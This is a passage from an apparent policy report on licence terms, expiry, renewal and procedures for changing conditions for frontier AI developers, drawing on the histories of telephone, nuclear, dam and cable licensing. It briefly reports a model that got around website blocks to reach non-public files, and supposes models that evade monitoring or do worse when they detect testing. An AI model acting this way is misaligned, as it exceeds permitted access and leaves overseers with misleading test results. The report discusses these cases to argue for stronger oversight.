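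But these returns are weak evidence about the 21-year rule. At least twelve of the seventeen companies started after Parliament had relaxed it, and the Liverpool price reflected the value of a profitable business rather than second-hand equipment. An investor in 1883 could not have known that the councils would be so generous. Both the Act and the crash probably mattered, and the Act's price rule may have done as much damage as its 21-year term. A company that expects a fair price when its licence ends has much less reason to care how long the licence lasts.

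The longer term didn't solve the problem of changing technology. In a Lords debate in March 1888, recorded in Hansard, one speaker called the 1882 Act obsolete because an electrician who had once hesitated to supply a house a mile away would now supply houses thirty miles away. Parliament had organised the industry around town councils, and a 42-year term gave that arrangement more time to become outdated.

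In London, the government insisted that every company's licence end on the same day. According to Hansard, an MP complained in 1895 that new companies would get fewer than 42 years, since almost seven had already passed. A common end date for AI licences would let a government revise every developer's conditions at once, so that none could complain that its rivals had easier terms. However, a startup that entered in the fourth year of a five-year cycle would get only one year, so newcomers would need a guaranteed minimum term.

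### The last years of the National Telephone Company

The history of the National Telephone Company shows how a known end date affects a business that the public relies on. British courts had ruled that the Post Office's telegraph monopoly also covered telephones, so private telephone companies needed a licence from the Post Office. All these licences were to end on 31 December 1911. By 1889 the main companies had merged into the National Telephone Company, which ran nearly the whole system.

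The government could have bought the business earlier. The licence allowed a purchase at the end of 1904 on six months' notice, with an arbitrator to settle the price if necessary, as the Postmaster-General, Lord Stanley, told Parliament that March (Hansard, 1904). In June he decided against it, saying in another answer that a compulsory purchase would not be in the public interest (Hansard, 1904).

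He then had to plan for 1911. Herbert Samuel, Postmaster-General by then, described the options in a speech to the House of Commons that year (Hansard, 1911). The government could have extended the licence, but it didn't want to leave an essential monopoly in private hands. It could have built a second telephone network and let the company's become worthless, but that would have wasted a valuable system and given the company no reason to maintain it during its last six years.

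In 1905 the government agreed to buy the equipment when the licence ended. It would pay what the equipment was worth in place, as part of a working system, but nothing for goodwill or future profits. It could also reject any equipment that did not meet agreed specifications or the Post Office's needs. The agreement was meant to keep the company investing, because the company would get its money back for anything useful it built.

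This worked in part. Britain had about 200,000 telephones in 1901 and 600,000 ten years later, and the company ran roughly five in every six of them. But it had little reason to build more than it would need before its licence ended. In 1909 the Post Office was still negotiating with it over equipment for use after 1911, according to Hansard (1909). The company was ready to meet demand until then, but hadn't agreed to provide spare capacity for later. The Post Office was also supplying some equipment itself and renting it to the company.

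The Post Office took over on time and found a system with almost no room to grow. Samuel told the Commons in 1913 that the approaching end of the licence had "arrested" development to no small extent (Hansard, *Revenue Departments Post Office Vote 3*). In its last year, the company had also taken hundreds of staff off their normal work to list its equipment for the arbitration, so construction fell behind. In London, 30,000 customers were connected to the wrong exchange.

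Dublin had no spare wires. When an MP asked about people there who had waited six months or more for a telephone, Samuel admitted considerable delay and said many other places had the same shortage (Hansard, 1913). In Hansard's *Telephone Service*, he gave a similar explanation for slow connections elsewhere. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that he planned to spend about £3 million on new equipment in 1913–14.

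Samuel had a reason to blame the company, since customers were complaining about a service he now ran. He also mentioned severe storms and a shortage of skilled workers. Still, the lack of spare wires is what one would expect from a company that knew it was leaving. The 1905 agreement did much more to protect what the company had already built than to encourage it to build for its successor.

The two sides could not agree on a price either. The company claimed about £21 million, and more than a year after the handover the arbitrators awarded it about £12.5 million. Customers did not have to wait for the result, because the agreement separated the transfer from the dispute over price. An AI licence should also keep the two separate.

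### How long licences last today

Reactors, dams and radio stations have very different terms. The table shows the usual rules.

| Licence | Length | What renewal requires | If the decision is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear reactor | Up to 40 years, then up to 20 more at each renewal | The holder shows that it can manage the ageing of long-lived parts | The old licence continues if the holder applied at least five years before its end |
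| American private dam | Up to 50 years, then 30 to 50 at each renewal | The holder applies at least two years early, and its plan for the river has to compete with any rival's | The regulator issues yearly licences on the old terms |
| American radio or television station | Up to eight years | The station has served the public interest, with no serious violations or pattern of abuse | The old licence continues |
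| British mobile phone spectrum | Often 20 years at first, then no end date | The holder keeps paying annual fees | No decision is needed; the regulator can withdraw the licence on five years' notice |

These licence lengths depend only loosely on how long the equipment lasts. The 40-year limit on American reactor licences came from concerns about economics and competition, and many reactors now have permission to run for 60 or 80 years. British nuclear site licences have no end date, but the operator must carry out a full safety review about every ten years.

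A fixed term also gives the state little chance to start afresh if the rules limit what the regulator can consider at renewal. When the American nuclear regulator renews a licence, it looks mainly at ageing and leaves most other questions to everyday supervision. Renewal is even easier for American broadcasters, because since 1996 their regulator has not been allowed to consider a rival applicant unless it has first decided to refuse the existing licence holder.

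A regulator can still use renewal to shut down a licensed project. In 1997 the American dam regulator refused a new licence for the Edwards Dam in Maine and ordered its removal, because it blocked migrating fish and produced only 3.5 megawatts. Hardly anyone depended on its electricity. Refusing to renew an AI developer's licence would be much harder if the country's hospitals depended on its model.

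When a regulator is late in deciding on a licence renewal, the delay usually favours the licence holder. The licence for a group of dams on the Klamath River, in Oregon and California, expired in 2006. The dams kept running on yearly licences until the regulator approved the removal of four of them in 2022, so conditions from the 1950s lasted sixteen years past their end date. If an AI licence also continued on its old terms during a review, a developer with outdated conditions would gain from every delay. It would make more sense to let the developer continue for a short, fixed period under the regulator's current safety rules.

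### Ending on an event instead of a date

The economists Eduardo Engel, Ronald Fischer and Alexander Galetovic designed a licence for toll roads that ends when the company has collected a set amount of revenue. The government fixes the tolls and a discount rate, which makes later income count for less. Companies bid the total discounted revenue they want, and the lowest bid wins and becomes the set amount. Chile used this method in 1998 for the motorway from Santiago to Valparaíso.

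Suppose an AI developer bids $12 billion and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The licence ends during the fourth year if the developer earns $4 billion a year, but lasts until the tenth if it earns only $2 billion. The developer therefore carries much less of the risk that demand will be lower than expected. The government can also calculate a fair price for an early buy-out by taking the part of the $12 billion not yet earned and subtracting the running costs that the developer would save.

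However, if the developer earned $1 billion a year, the licence would never end, because $1 billion a year forever is worth only $10 billion at that discount rate. Such a licence therefore needs a maximum length. The method also suits roads better than AI. Cars on a road are easy to count, but a developer sells many models in many countries and could book its revenue elsewhere. A company that will earn the same total in any case also has little reason to improve its service to attract more customers. Because revenue doesn't measure danger, this method should at most decide how long a subsidy or an exclusive right lasts, and the safety conditions need a separate timetable.

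Another option is a permit with no end date that gives the state the right to buy the business. Wisconsin introduced these for its utilities in 1907. A company could keep operating until its city bought it at a price set by a state commission. This avoids the decline in investment before a known end date, provided the company trusts the commission to set a fair price. But the state has to start the buy-out itself, and nothing forces it to review the conditions. Buy-outs also suit AI poorly, because a model may be outdated within a year of the government buying it, whereas a city can use a waterworks for decades.

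The end of the licence could also depend on safety. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how countries that had agreed to cap training computation should decide when to relax the cap. Although this is an agreement between states, the same question arises for any temporary condition in a company's licence. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole treaty.

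He judges possible conditions for ending the limits partly by whether they track the real danger and whether everyone can tell when they have been met. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Developers could also prepare for a burst of work on that day, and lobbyists could plan their campaigns around it. A condition based on progress in safety research would be more accurate, but experts would argue about whether it had been met. A period without AI accidents would be easy to check but weak evidence about more powerful models, and someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident on purpose.

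Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the countries could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

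A country that wanted the limits to end could refuse every proposed condition and then refuse the two-year extension. Finke suggests that the agreement of some of the countries could be enough, which would reduce this problem. A licence normally has the opposite default, because the developer loses its permission if nothing happens. The drafter of a temporary safety condition should therefore make it continue until someone shows that it is no longer needed.

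### Chips that stop working when the licence expires

An expiry date is only useful if the developer stops the licensed activity when it passes. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose building this enforcement into the chips. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could refuse to run a very large computation unless the chip held an unexpired licence. It could also block the chip if it did not receive a software update every three months, for example.

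The developer would have to keep asking for permission, so the government would no longer have to find the data centre, get a court order and send someone to switch it off. The rules could also change with each update. Nobody has yet built a version secure enough to resist a determined government. Petrie and colleagues believe some form of the idea is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. They also accept that it could govern only the most advanced AI.

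The larger worry is that whoever issues the updates can switch the chips off. In June 2026 the American government had to send Anthropic a directive to get two models withdrawn, and the public soon knew about it. With these chips, an official could get the same result by not sending an update. Theft of the keys used to approve updates, or an ordinary software fault, could also have this effect. Foreign customers would have good reason to fear that their hospitals depended on another country's goodwill.

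Petrie and colleagues discuss several ways to set the rules, from letting the chip's owner decide to requiring a group of states to agree. Requiring several states to agree would make it harder for one government to abuse the switch, but if the chips needed the states' active approval every three months to keep running, any state with a veto could stop them by doing nothing. It would be safer to require fresh approval only for large new training runs and let existing services continue. Petrie and colleagues also describe giving a state access to a model in a way that nobody can later revoke. That would reassure a dependent country, but nobody could then use the switch to cut off its access if the model turned out to be dangerous.

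### What to settle before the licence ends

Ending an AI licence is more complicated than ending a telephone licence, which left wires and exchanges that the Post Office could use. The parties should agree at the start on what happens when the licence ends, while neither knows which of them will want to leave.

**Model weights.** If the developer has published its weights, ending the licence can't recall them. The licence can still require the developer to report newly discovered dangers and help fix them for some years afterwards. There is a useful precedent in British nuclear law, under which an operator that gives up its licence stays responsible for the site until the regulator is satisfied that the danger from radiation has gone. The danger from published weights could last forever, so an AI licence would need to limit this responsibility, perhaps to ten years. It would also need money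 set aside in advance in case the company fails. If the weights have stayed private, the developer should have to keep guarding them or delete them under supervision, because a company that has lost its licence may have less money to secure a dangerous model than it had before.

**Running services.** A hospital's software shouldn't stop working the moment the developer's licence ends. If the licence ended for an ordinary reason, the developer could keep the existing version running for a year while its customers move elsewhere, but release no new models. If the regulator refused renewal because the model was dangerous, the service might have to stop within hours, and the hospital would need a backup supplier it was already paying for.

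**Customers and staff.** In 1911 the National Telephone Company held about £1.6 million that customers had paid in advance. It had to hand this over in cash to the Post Office, which also took on the company's 18,000 workers. AI customers may also have paid for a year of service in advance, and they will want copies of their data and any settings they have developed. If a public body takes over the service, it will need people who understand it, so the licence should let it hire the developer's engineers without breaching their contracts.

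Test results, accident reports and security logs are most useful to the regulator when a developer is leaving, which is also when the developer has least reason to keep them. The licence could require the developer to file copies with the regulator every few months throughout the term, which would make it harder to hide embarrassing records at the end. A new supplier should get the safety information it needs, but not its rival's trade secrets.

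**The burden of proof at renewal.** An existing developer has a large advantage at renewal because its users already know its service and replacing it would be disruptive, as American cities found with their cable companies. If the regulator also had to prove that the developer no longer deserved a licence, it would probably renew almost every time. The developer should therefore have to show that it has kept its conditions and that its safeguards can deal with its current models. In the United States, constitutional protections for speech may still require the government to justify refusing to let a company publish a model. Even then, the licence could require the developer to hand over complete and recent evidence, and the regulator could treat an application without it as never made.

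The parties should also agree what happens if the regulator hasn't decided on renewal when the licence expires. Automatic renewal would reward a developer for overwhelming the regulator with paperwork, but if the licence simply lapsed, the developer would be penalised for the regulator's lack of staff. The licence could extend permission for existing models by six months under the current safety rules, but withhold it for new models until the regulator decides. Customers would keep their service in the meantime, and the developer would still want a prompt decision.

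## Providing a lawful way to change the conditions

During a five-year licence, a developer will release many models, and some of them will make the original conditions look too weak or pointless. Renewal comes too late to fix this, and a legislature can't amend a statute every few months. If the licence has no procedure for changing its conditions, they will change anyway, either because the developer and the regulator make a private deal or because the regulator stops enforcing outdated conditions. A written procedure at least lets outsiders learn of a change beforehand and object to it.

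### What the procedure has to settle

Suppose a licence requires the developer to test whether each new model can carry out cyberattacks. In the second year, an outside researcher finds that the models do worse when they can tell they are being tested, so the results have understated the models' abilities.

The procedure has to establish what triggers a review and who may propose a change. A fixed date is certain to arrive but may be a year away. An event, such as a serious incident, brings a faster response, but people can dispute whether it has happened. If only the regulator can propose changes, the researcher's finding may never lead to one. If anyone can force a full review, the developer's rivals can overwhelm the regulator with proposals. One compromise is to let anyone petition and require the regulator to reply with reasons within, say, sixty days.

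The developer holds most of the evidence. A regulator that has to show the tests are misleading needs access to the model and to the developer's own results, so the licence should grant that access from the start.

If only the developer can appeal decisions about changing the conditions, the regulator will face challenges for being too strict but never for being too lenient, which will probably affect what it decides.

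Which terms apply in the meantime also matters. As with a late renewal, the developer benefits from delay if the old terms stay in force, but if the new test applies at once, the developer bears the effects of any mistake until a court corrects it.

### British telephone licences

The British government licensed British Telecommunications (BT) in June 1984, shortly before selling most of the company to private investors. Under the *Telecommunications Act 1984*, a regulator called the Director General of Telecommunications could change the licence's conditions in two ways.

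The Director could change BT's licence by agreement if he published the proposed change with his reasons, allowed at least 28 days for objections and got BT's consent. If BT refused, he could ask the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, an independent competition body, to investigate. The Commission normally had six months to report on whether BT's conduct was likely to harm the public interest, and whether a new condition could prevent the harm. If it answered yes to both, the Director had to change the licence, with or without BT's consent. He had to consider the Commission's suggested wording but could choose his own.

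Ministers could veto a change on grounds of national security or foreign relations. They could also block a change agreed between the regulator and the licence holder if ministers thought it should go through an inquiry first. This was a useful check on regulators being too accommodating to licence holders.

The possibility of an inquiry gave both sides a reason to settle. BT risked months of questioning and worse terms, while the Director risked a public finding that he was wrong. In 1995, BT rejected the Director's terms for sharing the cost of letting customers keep their numbers when they moved to a rival. He referred the dispute to the Commission, which found against BT and made it bear most of the cost.

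Parliament later changed the consent rule in the *Electronic Communications Act 2000*. Under the amended *Telecommunications Act 1984*, the Director could meet the requirement by explaining why he considered a change deregulatory. This made it easier to remove duties than to add them. Ministers could also bypass the procedure, as they did in 1999, when *The Telecommunications (Licence Modification)* regulations amended BT's licence directly.

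Britain has since moved away from requiring companies' consent to licence changes. In 2003 it replaced individual telephone licences with general conditions that the regulator sets for the whole industry, subject to appeal. Since 2011 the energy regulator, Ofgem, has been able to change a gas or electricity licence after consulting, and a company that objects must appeal to the competition authority. Other affected licence holders and the official consumer body can appeal too. The authority normally has four months to decide, or six if the dispute concerns price limits. The new condition usually applies during the appeal, although the authority can suspend it. Parliament made a similar change for water companies in 2021.

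Under the old system, a company could block a change by doing nothing, and the regulator had to start an inquiry. Now a company that objects has to appeal and show that the regulator made a mistake. The new system suits AI better, because a six-month inquiry into each disputed condition would leave the regulator permanently behind.

### The nuclear backfit rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can raise its safety standards without a plant owner's consent, but its backfit rule limits when it can apply new requirements to plants it has already approved. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design or procedures that the owner has to make because the NRC has adopted a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one.

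Under *Backfitting*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must write a systematic analysis before requiring a change to a nuclear plant. It can require the change only if the change would substantially increase the protection of the public and that increase justifies the cost, including any income lost while the plant is shut for the work.

The NRC can skip this test if the change brings a plant into line with rules or commitments it should already meet. The same applies if the change is necessary for "adequate protection", the minimum safety that every plant must provide, or if the NRC is redefining what counts as adequate. It still has to explain its reasons in writing, though in an emergency it can do so after acting. The NRC can consider cost when choosing between ways of reaching adequate protection, but not when deciding whether to require it.

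That last point took a lawsuit to settle. According to the NRC, a federal appeals court threw out the 1985 version of the rule in 1987 because it didn't make clear whether the NRC would consider cost when deciding what protection was adequate. The NRC issued a clearer version in 1988.

The NRC applied both parts of the rule after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. It ordered American plants to prepare portable pumps and generators, and didn't have to weigh the cost because it considered this necessary for adequate protection. In 2015 it decided against requiring some reactors to fit external filters to their emergency vents, after analysis found that the added safety would not justify the expense.

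The cost test would be much harder to apply to AI. Suppose a regulator wants a developer to add a second monitoring system that costs $40 million a year, to reduce the risk of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage. If the system cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, it prevents $100 million of expected damage a year and passes the test. If it cuts the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it prevents only $10 million a year and fails. Nuclear engineers can estimate such chances partly from decades of records on how often pumps and valves break. Nobody has comparable records for frontier models, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten, so whoever wrote the estimate would in effect decide the case.

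An AI regulator would therefore rely heavily on the adequate protection exception. A developer could fairly object that a regulator free to redefine "adequate" can demand almost anything. Written reasons and a right of appeal reduce that problem. The regulator could also publish in advance the kinds of harm it will never weigh against cost, such as help with biological weapons.

Another weakness of the backfit rule as a model is that the NRC wrote it and can rewrite it. Power Magazine reports that the NRC has proposed, under related rules, raising the threshold for design changes after reactor construction has started. An AI statute should contain the main parts of the change procedure, so that the regulator can update the conditions but not the limits on its own power.

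### Reopeners in dam licences

The regulator of American dams generally can't alter a licence unless the holder agrees, so it includes reopener articles, clauses that leave particular questions open. A standard one lets the regulator order reasonable changes to a dam's structures or operation to protect fish and wildlife, after notice and a chance for a hearing.

A reopener works well when the parties know which question they can't yet answer. They may not know how many fish will get past a new dam, for example, but they know it will matter. The holder can still rely on everything else in the licence, and a bank can estimate the most that the open question might cost.

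The weakness of a reopener is that the regulator may never use it. In 1999 the US government listed a population of salmon as threatened, and some of them lived below a hydroelectric project on Butte Creek in California. The project's 1980 licence had a reopener. Conservationists wanted the regulator to begin a formal consultation about the salmon, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that it didn't have to. The law required consultation when an agency took an action, and leaving a power unused didn't count as one.

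An AI reopener should therefore require the regulator to decide. The licence could allow changes to the limit on how much computation a model may use to answer a question, and require the regulator to announce each January whether it will change that limit and why. The regulator could still leave the limit unchanged, but it would have to defend that choice in public.

### Europe's adjustable threshold

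Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. The European Commission can change that number and add other measures, such as benchmarks, through a delegated act, which is a rule it makes under a power lent by the legislature.

The Commission consults national experts before it adopts the change. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The legislature gave the Commission this power for five years from August 2024, and the Commission keeps it after that unless the Parliament or the Council opposes an extension. Either can also revoke it at any time.

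The rules also allow some flexibility for individual models. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it isn't as capable as the threshold implies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment, but has to wait at least six months.

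This is a good procedure for changing a number, since three to six months is fast by legislative standards and elected politicians keep a veto. But the Commission only has to act "when necessary", so it has no deadline for reviewing the number. It can also change only who owes the extra duties, not what those duties are. If the Act required the wrong kind of test, the Commission could apply that test to more models, but only the legislature could replace it.

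### Australia's sixth duty

Australia plans to make adaptation a duty in its own right. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an article by an Australian law firm, companies would have to:

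- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

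The plan followed an incident on 18 June 2026. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around the blocks on a government website that publishes Medicare statistics and reached files that weren't public. The government said the data was aggregated and included no personal details. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't alert the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff check once a day. The harm was small, but the government couldn't do much about a more serious intrusion if it learned of it three months late.

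The government has not settled most of the details, including which companies the duties will cover, what counts as a serious risk or an incident, what "rapidly" means, how evaluators will get access to confidential models, how large the penalties will be, and when the duties will start. A parliamentary committee filled in some of the gaps in its final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. The committee wants evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". It would also bar regulators from penalising a company on the basis of its mandatory reports of unauthorised activity, though they could still investigate independently. None of this was law by early December.

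The sixth duty makes change an ordinary part of compliance, so a company couldn't claim that it had agreed only to the standards of 2027. But how well the duty works depends on the procedure for updates, and the government has yet to explain who will issue them, how much notice companies will get and whether anyone can appeal. A regulator could use such an open duty to demand almost anything, or could make it ineffective by issuing no updates.

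### A procedure for AI, and how long it takes

The table combines the most useful parts of these procedures for an AI licence.

| Part | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A fixed review every year, plus any serious incident or any sign that a required test has stopped working |
| Proposal | The regulator or the developer can propose a change; anyone else can petition and must get a reasoned reply within 60 days |
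| Evidence | The developer hands over its test results; the regulator has to show that the change would reduce a harm named in the licence |
| Decision | The regulator decides after at least 28 days' notice and publishes its reasons |
| Appeal | The developer or a public body representing users can appeal to a specialist tribunal, which has four months to rule |
| In the meantime | A stricter duty applies unless the tribunal suspends it; a weaker one waits until the appeal is over |

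A thorough review takes much longer than this. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a new NRC rule that sets strict deadlines to speed up disputed licensing cases. The most complex cases, such as applications to build a reactor, usually follow an 18-month schedule, and licence amendments generally follow a 12-month one.

Suppose an AI developer releases a new model every three months, and the length of task its models can complete doubles every four months. After 18 months, or four and a half doublings, the latest model could complete tasks about 23 times as long as those the model that prompted the review could complete. Even after 12 months, the tasks could be eight times as long. The next table compares a full review alone with one supported by faster steps.

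| Month | Newest model | Full review alone | Full review with faster steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model 1, which an outside tester finds can evade the developer's monitoring | The regulator opens a review | The regulator also issues a temporary order for extra monitoring, which expires after three months |
| 3 | Model 2 | It gathers evidence | An interim duty replaces the order, after notice and objections |
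| 7 | Model 3 | It drafts a rule about Model 1 | A tribunal has ruled on the developer's appeal |
| 12 | Model 5 | It holds hearings | The regulator adds evidence from Models 2 to 5 |
| 18 | Model 7 | The new duty begins | The regulator confirms, changes or drops the interim duty |

If the regulator used only the full review, the developer would release Models 2 to 6 under the old terms, and the new duty might not suit Model 7. The faster steps don't give the regulator any more knowledge in the third month, so some interim duties will turn out to be mistakes. But a mistake would last at most fifteen months before the full review corrected it, and the developer could appeal much sooner.

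### Emergency powers that expire

The temporary order in the table needs a separate legal power, because even 28 days' notice is too long if a model is already helping someone to attack a hospital. Because the order expires automatically, the regulator can act on weak evidence without committing itself to a permanent rule. The expiry also puts pressure on the regulator to find out quickly whether it was right.

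Under American workplace safety law, an emergency standard takes effect immediately and also serves as the proposal for a permanent one, which the regulator is supposed to finish through the ordinary procedure within six months. In June 2021 the regulator issued an emergency standard to protect health workers from Covid-19, but withdrew most of it that December because it could not finish the permanent version in time. The deadline stopped a temporary rule from becoming permanent through inaction, but it also removed protection from health workers while the virus was still spreading fast.

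The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how a government can misuse an emergency power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". The Commerce Department cited a statute on "interim controls" and a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, but its order covered foreign nationals from every country. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the parliamentary inquiry noted that Australian researchers and companies had lost access to the most advanced models.

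Anthropic had to negotiate to get the controls lifted. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that lifted them, in which the Commerce Secretary recorded what Anthropic had agreed to do, including working with the government on standards and releases for "future models". Those terms may be reasonable, but an emergency about two models had led to a promise about models that didn't yet exist, and outsiders had no chance to comment.

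An expiry date alone wouldn't prevent this. A company that is losing money every day may promise a great deal to get its model back in the second week, even if the order would lapse in the sixth. The statute could therefore require any promise made during an emergency to be published, and to lapse with the order unless the regulator adopts it through the ordinary procedure.

Governments can also keep renewing a temporary measure. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it, and presidents have continued the one declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since. If the official who issued an AI order can also renew it, that official can extend it indefinitely without anyone else's approval. It would be safer to require a court or the legislature to approve any renewal, based on evidence gathered since the first order.

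The power should also be limited to adding protections. Otherwise, a government that wanted a new model for its armed forces could declare an emergency and suspend the safety tests.

### Rules that tighten more easily than they loosen

Under the suggested procedure, a stricter duty applies during an appeal, while a weaker one has to wait until the appeal is decided. A one-way rule goes further by letting the regulator add a duty quickly on reasonable suspicion, but relax it only once someone has shown that the public will stay as safe.

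American energy law bars the government from weakening an efficiency standard for household appliances once it has set one. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration required new central air conditioners to be 30 per cent more efficient. The Bush administration tried to reduce this to 20 per cent, but a federal appeals court restored the original figure in 2004 because the new officials had no lawful way to lower it.

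The objection to one-way rules is that they preserve mistakes as effectively as good standards. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Chemists then learned to detect much smaller traces. By the 1980s, a new pesticide that posed a tiny cancer risk could be barred from some foods while an older and more dangerous one stayed on the market. When regulators tried to allow negligible risks, a court ruled in 1992 that the statute did not permit it. Congress exempted pesticide residues from the ban in 1996.

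The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, similarly complains that reactor rules have not kept pace with technology and contain "unnecessary conservatism". AI rules are likely to contain more mistakes than either example, because regulators will write them faster and know less. Strict rules can also reduce safety. For example, delaying a model that could find weaknesses in hospital software leaves those weaknesses open for longer.

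A one-way rule can protect the level of safety without freezing the method. ARI's proposed federal standards would do this. Suppose a licence requires a person to approve every change that an AI system makes to the developer's security software, and the developer builds an automated reviewer and asks to use it instead. The developer plants 100 flaws among 10,000 changes and gives the same batch to the human reviewers and the automated one. If the human reviewers find 60 flaws and the automated one finds 85, the regulator has a good reason to allow the switch, provided that the flaws were realistic and an outsider chose them. The 1958 food law had no such way to change the method while protecting the level of safety.

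The regulator should also have to answer such a request within a fixed time. Otherwise, a duty that no longer helps anyone could last for years simply because nobody reviewed the request.

Duties made in a hurry should also expire unless a full review confirms them. But if every duty expired automatically, a government could deregulate by doing nothing. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports that the NRC has proposed conditional expiry dates for several regulations it considers obsolete, including one on aircraft assessment. That may be sensible for rules that really are obsolete, but a government that wanted weaker AI rules could attach expiry dates to good ones and let them lapse.

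One-way rules, such as prior permission, best suit irreversible steps like publishing a model's weights. If the rule proves too strict, the developer can still publish later, although it may have lost customers in the meantime. For duties such as the format of a quarterly report, being too strict does about as much harm as being too lenient, so the regulator should be able to loosen them as easily as it tightened them.

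## Guarding against renegotiation that weakens the conditions

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety testing and, in the third year of its licence, asks to cut this to $40 million under the procedure for changing conditions. It may be asking because some of the tests no longer find problems, or because the country's hospitals now depend on its model and it thinks the regulator will find it harder to refuse.

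### Repair or exploitation?

Economists call a renegotiation "Pareto improving" if it helps at least one side and hurts nobody, and "rent shifting" if one side gains at the other's expense. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* allows for both kinds in its model of how governments reopen contracts. The people a safety licence protects have to count as a side, because a developer and an overworked regulator may both prefer a shorter audit even though it leaves everyone else less safe.

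A regulator can rarely tell from the request alone whether a change is a real repair or the developer is exploiting its position, because an exploitative developer will also describe the change as a repair. The regulator therefore has to look at the circumstances.

| Question | Suggests a repair | Suggests exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the problem? | Something outside the developer's control, such as a test that new models have made useless | The developer's own low bid, debts or delays |
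| When did the request come? | After an event that outsiders can check | Soon after the award, or once the state had come to depend on the service |
| What would replace the duty? | Another duty that protects people as well | Less protection, or a promise to do better later |
| Who would get the relief? | Every developer with the same problem | Only the one that asked |
| What happens if the regulator refuses? | The developer keeps complying, at a higher cost | The developer warns that the service will suffer |

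None of these signs is proof. An early request can be genuine when the technology changes every few months, and a company that warns of failure may really be running out of money. The third question is the hardest for a developer to evade, because the regulator can compare the old protection with the new.

### The debate over franchise bidding

In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), the economist Harold Demsetz argued that a monopoly may not need a regulator if companies compete to become the monopolist. In one of his examples, a single factory can make all of a state's car number plates more cheaply than two could, but many companies can still bid for the job, and the state can choose the one that offers drivers the lowest price. The Victorian reformer Edwin Chadwick had the same idea a century earlier, and the World Bank credits him with the phrase "competition for the field".

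Number plates are an easy case because the state can buy next year's plates from someone else. Demsetz set aside long-lasting equipment and uncertainty about the future as "irrelevant complications", but Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, thought they were the main difficulty.

When a city auctions a franchise, the bidders are roughly equal. A few years later the winner has laid its cables, trained its staff and learned what the service really costs. If it then asks for better terms, the city can't simply turn to the second-best bidder, which would have to build another network or buy the existing one from an owner that knows its condition far better. A long franchise will need changes as costs and technology change, and the city has to negotiate each of them with a single company. Short franchises let rivals compete more often, but the city then has to value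 the equipment at every handover, relying on accounts the company keeps.

Williamson's example was cable television in Oakland, California. In 1970 the city invited bids for a franchise with two services, a basic one called System A and one with extra programmes called System B. It chose the winner by the monthly price of System A alone, although most subscribers ended up buying System B. Focus Cable bid $1.70, and the next two bids were $3.48 and $5.95.

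Focus soon fell behind schedule. Its estimate of the construction cost rose from about $12 million to about $21 million, fewer people subscribed than it had expected, and it asked the city for easier terms. Oakland could have cancelled the franchise, but that would have meant lawsuits, interrupted service for existing subscribers, and an admission that the council had chosen badly. The city instead let Focus build a simpler network with fewer channels and take longer to build it. The losing bidders had no chance to quote a price for that smaller network.

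Whether Focus planned this from the start or was just too optimistic, the city had the same problem. Williamson concluded that enforcing such a franchise requires much of the administrative machinery of ordinary regulation, so bidding saves less than Demsetz hoped.

Victor Goldberg took the argument further in *Regulation and Administered Contracts* (1976), which describes regulation itself as a long contract that an agency administers for customers who can't each negotiate with the company. The company wants a secure right to serve because it has to invest for decades, and customers want a secure right to the service because they arrange their lives around it. Nobody can write down in advance everything the two sides will need, so somebody has to keep adjusting the terms. On this view, a government that picks a licence holder by auction still needs an agency to administer the contract afterwards.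 Crocker and Masten (1996) trace many central ideas of transaction-cost economics, which studies the cost of making and policing agreements, to this debate.

Oakland was a single case, and Williamson chose it because it illustrated his point. London Underground later tendered a thirty-year contract to run and renew its electricity network, and *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* reports that Oakland's problems did not appear there. London Underground was a better-informed customer than a city council buying cable television for the first time. The contract also had a break clause, which Transport for London used to end it in 2013, after fifteen years.

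### What happened to concessions and cable franchises

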